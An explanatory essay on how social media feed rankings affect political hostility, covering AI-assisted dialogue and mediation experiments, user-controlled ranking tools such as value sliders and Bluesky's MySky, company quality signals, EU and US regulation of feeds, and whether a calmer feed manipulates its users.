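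Sean Westwood, one of the three authors, blames political and media systems that reward outrage. As long as they do, Westwood told Dartmouth, "any individual-level effort to depolarize is up against a powerful, unending tide". On this view, platforms should stop promoting hostile posts before they add friendly ones. The experiments that moved hostile posts down give this some support, though their effects were also modest. Dartmouth adds that genuine dialogue remains the most effective remedy, though it is hard to provide on a large scale.

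### AI as an editor and mediator

AI could make dialogue cheaper by doing some of a human moderator's work. Lisa Argyle, Christopher Bail and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), using online chats about gun control between people who disagreed. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 suggested ways to reword one person's messages before that person sent them. The suggested versions restated the partner's point, acknowledged the partner's feelings or were more polite. The writer could accept, edit or ignore them.

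If Ruth typed "You people care more about rifles than children", the software might suggest "I can see you want to keep your family safe, and I'm worried about mine too". The partners of people who received this help thought more highly of the conversation and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views. Opinions on gun control did not measurably change. This is a better use of a chatbot's tendency to agree than sycophancy, because it reassures the user's opponent instead of the user.

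An AI system can also write for a whole group. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The software chose the draft with the broadest predicted support, the members criticised it, and the language model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and opinions within the groups had moved closer together by the end.

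Bridging-based ranking needs somebody to have already written a post that both sides like, whereas this system can write one. However, the members had agreed to spend time looking for common ground, and they can accept a statement without liking one another. A polite summary may also hide a conflict that people need to settle. If the council must decide whether to build the shelter on Ruth's street, a statement that everyone cares about homelessness doesn't help much.

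AI doesn't automatically make a message more effective. One of Voelkel and colleagues' treatments was a chatbot that asked people to guess the parties' positions and then corrected them. It reduced hostility by 3.3 points, less than the average treatment did. In another experiment on political dialogue, versions with AI didn't consistently improve attitudes towards the other group more than versions without it.

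If Ruth knows that software in her feed may have reworded her opponent's reply, she may give her opponent less credit for its kindness. The software could also make contempt harder to recognise without reducing it. The experiment on gun control measured how people felt after one conversation, so it can't show what would happen if millions of people used such software every day.

### Whether warmer feelings protect democracy

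Much of the concern about affective polarisation rests on the idea that people who hate their opponents will let their own side break democratic rules. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021) argue for this link in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*. But hostility and weak support for democratic rules could occur together because they share a cause, such as a politician who encourages both.

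In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested the idea by changing people's feelings. In four of their five survey experiments, participants played a game in which another player could send them money. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and participants then decided how much to return. Participants believed that the player supported the other party and had decided whether to trust them based mainly on their politics. The player sent one group a large share in all three rounds and sent another group nothing.

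People who met a trusting opponent became much warmer towards the other party and less uncomfortable about contact with its supporters. But they did not become more supportive of democratic norms or of cooperation between the parties, and they did not judge their own party's members of Congress differently. A fifth experiment, which corrected people's beliefs about opponents and asked them to think about a friend in the other party, also left support for democratic norms unchanged. The researchers argue that when people make real political choices, things like the economy or a candidate's positions are more relevant than their general feelings about the parties.

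These experiments are limited as evidence about feeds. They mostly made people warmer, while critics accuse ranked feeds of making people colder, and becoming colder might have different consequences from becoming warmer. They also measured effects immediately, so they can't show what years of hostility do.

Voelkel and colleagues partly agree with Broockman and colleagues. Across their 25 treatments, reductions in hostility correlated only weakly with reductions in support for undemocratic practices (0.25) and hardly at all with reductions in support for violence (−0.02). But treatments that reduced hostility also tended to make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party (0.56). Someone may accept rule-breaking by their own party in principle but find it easier to vote against a candidate who breaks the rules if the other party winning seems less terrible.

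Only the four treatments that reduced hostility most also significantly reduced support for such candidates, which might explain why earlier studies with smaller effects on hostility didn't find a drop in support. The two treatments that reduced support for these candidates most were the correction about opponents' support for undemocratic actions and the video about democratic collapse, but both seem to have worked mainly by means other than reducing hostility.

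In a survey experiment in nine democracies, Eelco Harteveld, Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues told some participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common and asked them to list at least three similarities. According to the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, this reduced hostility by 3 to 10 points where it worked. Participants also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles.

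Berntzen concludes that "too much polarization is dangerous", but the results varied by country. In Britain and Poland, the exercise made people warmer and improved some attitudes to democracy. In Italy, people also became warmer, but some of their attitudes to democracy got worse. In the United States, the change in warmth was not statistically significant, and attitudes to democracy did not improve.

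Berntzen suggests that American researchers find no danger because their methods can't reduce polarisation in the United States. That doesn't explain the trust game, which made Americans much warmer towards their opponents without changing their support for democratic norms. A platform that wants to help Ruth get on with her Republican brother-in-law has reason to show her likeable opponents. To make her less willing to excuse rule-breaking by Democrats, it would probably do better to show her how few Republicans support rule-breaking.

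## Who chooses what the feed rewards

Someone has to decide whether a feed should try to influence Ruth's opinion of Republicans by showing her likeable ones or hiding insulting ones. That could be Ruth, the company that runs the platform, or a government.

People who set their own goals for a feed can often recognise the feed that results, but few users use such controls. Companies have found that ranking for quality can reduce use at first and increase it later, though many of their tests end too soon to show the later increase. Laws in the European Union and some US states now cover feeds, but regulators have used them mainly to address compulsive use and protect minors, and much less to address political hostility.

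### Why clicks and considered wishes differ

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and the host refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. The host is generous, and the only mistake is assuming that people want whatever they consume.

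Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a post is tempting enough, the impulsive side moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stop. The result depends on four quantities:

- **v** is the average value of a post to the reflective side, while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the same time.
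- **q** is the chance, after each post, that the reflective side wants another.
- **p** is the chance that a post tempts the user into the next one regardless, which the researchers call "moreishness".

**Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wants, and the second covers the posts the user scrolls through after they've had enough. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

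Suppose a post is worth 1.3 to Ruth, her time is worth 1 per post, and q is 0.9, so she wants ten posts on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts more tempting.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can measure the middle column but not the last one, so it sees Ruth's sessions get longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions leave the user with no benefit.

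A long session can also be a good sign. If posts hold Ruth's considered interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.923 while p stays at 0, she again reads 13 posts but gains 3.9. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two cases apart. A more tempting post may also be a better one, in which case session length and benefit rise together up to a point.

The model optimistically assumes that Ruth can predict what a visit will be worth to her, and it doesn't estimate how many real sessions are of each kind. But it shows why replacing greedy managers with well-meaning ones would not be enough. Even a browser extension built to help users would make the same mistake if it learned only from clicks.

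### Asking young adults what they want

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what young Americans clicked on with what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, based on how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone reacted to low-quality news but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. Of the 38 people who qualified, 34 had a gap, though a single careless like was apparently enough to produce one.

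The researchers then interviewed 20 people with a gap, aged 19 to 24. Each chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative, and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that user. These feeds resembled an engagement ranking even less than random orderings did. They put more reliable sources near the top and mixed left and right about as evenly as the engagement ranking did. Kim and colleagues think this suggests that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

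Milli and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Twitter, where ranking by stated preferences removed many of the opponents' posts. This is probably because their participants judged posts for themselves, while these participants chose for someone else. One of the latter placed Fox News next to CNN so that the fictional user would not see only one kind of content. People may be more willing to recommend a balanced mix to others than to read one themselves. The researchers had also balanced the stock of posts, which a real feed would not do.

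Four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined what a company would want. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. People like them need both a way to ask for accuracy and somebody to judge which posts are accurate.

### Sliders for 19 values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set the goal of their own feeds. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values, the list that Epstein and colleagues also used. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), and the software ranks posts by this formula:

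**Score = Σ (weight × strength of the value in the post)**

This is a weighted sum like X's, with values in place of predicted reactions. If Ruth sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for power gets 5 points. GPT-4o labeled posts about as well as a person. On 4,562 posts, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

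In March 2025, the researchers showed 141 people pairs of feeds made from their own X posts. One feed was in X's order, and the other ranked posts by a value the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their accuracy was 90 percent for caring but no better than chance (47 percent) for "interpersonal conformity", which means not upsetting others.

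In July 2025, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who moved more than one. If people guessed when they couldn't tell, they truly recognised their feed in about 45 percent of trials with one slider and 23 percent with several. A panel of 19 sliders therefore offers finer choices than most people can notice in their feed.

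Recognising a feed also doesn't show that someone prefers it. Each person took part in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have kept the feed for a week. The value-ranked order had almost no correlation (0.06) with X's order, and the researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also have a correlation of about zero, so the figure mainly shows that the sliders changed the order.

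The 47 people who could move all 19 sliders tended to choose settings that matched their own values. The tool is designed for this, but such choices could also create a new echo chamber. If Ruth turns tradition down to −1, she will see fewer posts by people who care about it, many of them Republicans.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a platform could let Ruth reduce tradition only to a level within the normal range for other users' feeds, or could add widely liked posts that express opposing values. They have tested neither idea, and both would reduce the control that the sliders give her.

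### MySky and the power of defaults

MySky, a feed that anyone on Bluesky can choose, has simpler controls. It comes from GreenEarth, the project that grew out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Users choose the sources of posts, such as accounts they follow, those accounts' likes, or popular posts elsewhere. They also set the balance between how engaging a post is likely to be and how constructive it seems. The constructiveness score is based on much the same qualities as the Downrank Toxic feed, so curiosity raises it and scapegoating lowers it. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" button explains the choice of each post.

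*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using the constructive feed by the end of August 2026. That number shows some demand, but it doesn't measure whether the feed changes how users feel about other people.

MySky is less likely to create an echo chamber than a feed built from personal values, because it rewards how people argue, not which side they take. On Bluesky, though, most of the constructive posts it can find will come from the left. MySky still based its score on Google's Perspective software in September, so its makers needed a replacement before Perspective closes at the end of the year.

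Bluesky has tens of millions of accounts, so 60,000 users is a small share, which is normal for such controls. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop of 18 people from industry and research, with seven large platforms represented. It reports that on most platforms, only a few percent of people used any ranking control apart from choosing whom to follow.

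An internal Meta document quoted in the same paper shows how much the default matters. Only 0.72 percent of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35 percent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. One platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find, but a tenfold increase from 1 percent would still reach only 10 percent of users. Simple, familiar switches can get more use. In 2023, about a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' sample had chosen the newest-first feed. Still, the company usually sets the default, and so decides for most people.

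### What companies have learned from quality signals

Companies have a good reason to rank by engagement. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) notes that people with engagement-ranked feeds are consistently more likely to keep using a platform than people with newest-first feeds. Twitter kept a group of users on a newest-first feed from 2016, and they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day, according to the workshop paper.

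Yet ranking by predicted engagement alone doesn't maximise even a company's own measure of success. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the early result was misleading.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube moved "trashy" and tabloid-style videos down | Viewing time fell 0.5% in three weeks | Viewing time had recovered and risen after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group | Posts seen rose about 0.4% in a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |

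The Facebook rules that mattered most were against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. People tire of being tricked, so it makes sense that removing tricks eventually benefits the platform. It is less clear that removing hostility does. The 2022 toxicity experiment, in which people spent 9 percent less time on Facebook, lasted only six weeks and may have ended before their use recovered. But the bridging feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for several months, and their users also spent less time on Facebook on average.

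Companies also ask a few randomly chosen users about a post, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the practice "far from pervasive" in the industry. The predictions are weak, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers. Even so, when Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test in 2020.

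In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by such surveys keeps users on a platform. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). The company asked viewers of short videos to rate how well each one matched their interests, from 1 to 5. In a test on more than 10 million people, ranking partly by predicted answers increased high ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent, and improved retention.

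Meta's question measures interest rather than benefit, so Ruth could truthfully say that a furious video about Republicans matches her interests perfectly. Videos that broke Meta's rules became only 0.34 percent less common. The quality of a survey-based feed is limited by the quality of its question, which the company writes.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. A platform can therefore choose the goal itself and present it as what its users want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world"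 because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

### Why a company might still decline

Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos would have looked like a failure in such a test. Cunningham adds that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, so a manager who gives up some of it for the company's long-run benefit may miss the team's target.

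The social benefit is also hard for a company to detect. According to the workshop paper, changes in ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Only the largest platforms have enough users to detect effects that small. And most of the benefit from calmer politics would go to the public, including people who never open the app, while the company would bear any loss of use.

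Companies therefore have good reason to adopt quality signals that increase use, but little reason to adopt others. Facebook did go further in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. But companies can also drop such goals on their own. X changed several of its ranking weights within four months in 2026 without asking its users.

### European rules on feeds

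The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. It does not specify what feeds should reward, but Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each feed that does not use profiling, which means automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A newest-first feed would qualify, as would a list of the most popular posts that is the same for everyone.

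The right to choose a feed gives users little control if the app resets their choice. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling when they close and reopen Facebook or Instagram. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act also require the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and reduce them, if necessary by changing how they recommend content. These risks include harm to civic discourse, elections, minors and mental health, so a feed that spreads political hostility could count as one. The European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

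On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, fining X €120 million for breaches of transparency rules, including a deceptive verification badge and poor advertising records (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The fine did not concern ranking, but on 26 January 2026 the Commission extended an existing investigation of X's recommendations. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the investigation covers all systemic risks, including those of X's switch to a system based on Grok.

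The other cases concern compulsive use and mental health. On 6 February 2026, the Commission found provisionally that TikTok's endless scrolling could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Its parent company, ByteDance, had reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would allow a fine of about $11 billion. In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram. It demanded that Meta disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*). It also objected to personalised recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*).

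The case that most directly concerns the feedback loop came on 6 November. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still respond or offer changes before the Commission decides.

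### American rules and free speech

US states have concentrated on minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The state's attorney general proposed rules for the law in September 2025, and it takes effect 180 days after the office issues the final version. California passed a similar law, SB 976, in September 2024. At first it covered only users a platform knew were minors. From 1 January 2027, it requires platforms to work out which users are adults.

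Both laws define an addictive feed mainly by its use of information about the user, regardless of what the feed rewards. They allow a newest-first feed of followed accounts, but would restrict a personalised feed designed to calm people down in the same way as one designed to enrage them. Tech and Social Cohesion make a similar complaint about a settlement in which Meta agreed to a newest-first option for teenagers, because the settlement presents the choice as ranking or no ranking.

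For adults, the main obstacle to regulation is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Florida and Texas passed laws limiting platforms' power to remove or demote posts. On 1 July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just to get a balance of views it prefers. A law that ordered platforms to promote posts with cross-party approval would probably face the same objection.

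The Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", which left open how far the Constitution protects ranking based only on engagement. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that an algorithm expresses anything if it just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. By that reasoning, the Constitution might give more protection to a feed that demotes insults on principle than to one that only counts reactions.

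Lower courts have begun to interpret this. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let most of California's law stand for now. It held that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on the facts of each platform, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. But it blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

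Protecting ranking as speech can also work against a platform. In an August 2024 case over the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok had recommended videos of a choking "challenge", the Third Circuit reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, they aren't covered by Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The Fourth Circuit, by contrast, held in February 2025 that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking.

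### Whether a calmer feed manipulates its users

Suppose X adopted the ranking that Piccardi and colleagues tested and Ruth became two points warmer towards Republicans. She never asked for this and would probably not notice, since about three-quarters of the participants saw no effect on their experience of X. A critic could fairly say that the company had changed her political feelings without her knowledge or consent. The critic might add that a company able to make voters warmer towards a party could also make them colder.

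Supporters of new feeds reply that every ranking affects people's attitudes. Tech and Social Cohesion write that "there are no neutral recommender systems", and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that ranking for engagement promotes some values over others even though nobody chose those values. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues supports this, because X's ordinary ranking changed people's views on current politics. Showing the newest posts first isn't neutral either.

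This reply shows that a platform can't avoid influencing people, but not that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. A landlord can't avoid affecting tenants' moods, but most tenants would object if the landlord adjusted the lighting to change how they vote.

A feed can rank insults lower because they are insults, and any warmth that follows comes from reading fewer of them. Ruth could look at that rule and decide whether she agrees with it. A feed could instead be optimised for warmth itself, using surveys to learn which posts make people warmer towards the other party and showing more of those. Such a system might end up hiding accurate reports of Republican misconduct because doing so works very well. Optimising for warmth is much closer to manipulation, even if both designs produce the same two-point rise on the thermometer.

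### Consent, disclosure and outside audits

Consent would answer part of the objection. A platform could show Ruth two or three plainly described feeds when she joins, with none preselected, and remind her of the choice every few months. She might choose in a hurry, but she would at least know she had a choice. Her consent would not cover the people who write the posts, however, such as the prisoner's sister, whose angry post about the sheriff might rank lower in a calmer feed.

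Disclosure would help people like her if it covered aims and results as well as formulas. X has published its weights, but not what it hopes to achieve with them or how each change affected users. In a more useful notice, the platform would say that it ranks insults lower, give an example, and report how people with this feed felt compared with people without it. American states may struggle to require such notices. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

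An outside audit could check whether the notice is true. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers access to data. X was fined partly because it failed to give researchers enough access. For a feed meant to change how people treat each other, the most informative audit would compare it with the old ranking in a randomly chosen group of users. The company would also have to log every other change it made during the audit, because such changes can easily affect the comparison, as Meta's emergency measures in 2020 showed.

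Auditors could also look for uneven treatment. In the experiment on X, the software flagged a larger share of political posts as hostile in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats'. An auditor with access to the posts could have people from both parties label a sample without seeing the software's labels, to find out how much of the gap came from the software's errors. If the software's labels were accurate, the platform would still have to decide whether to demote one party's posts more often than the other's.
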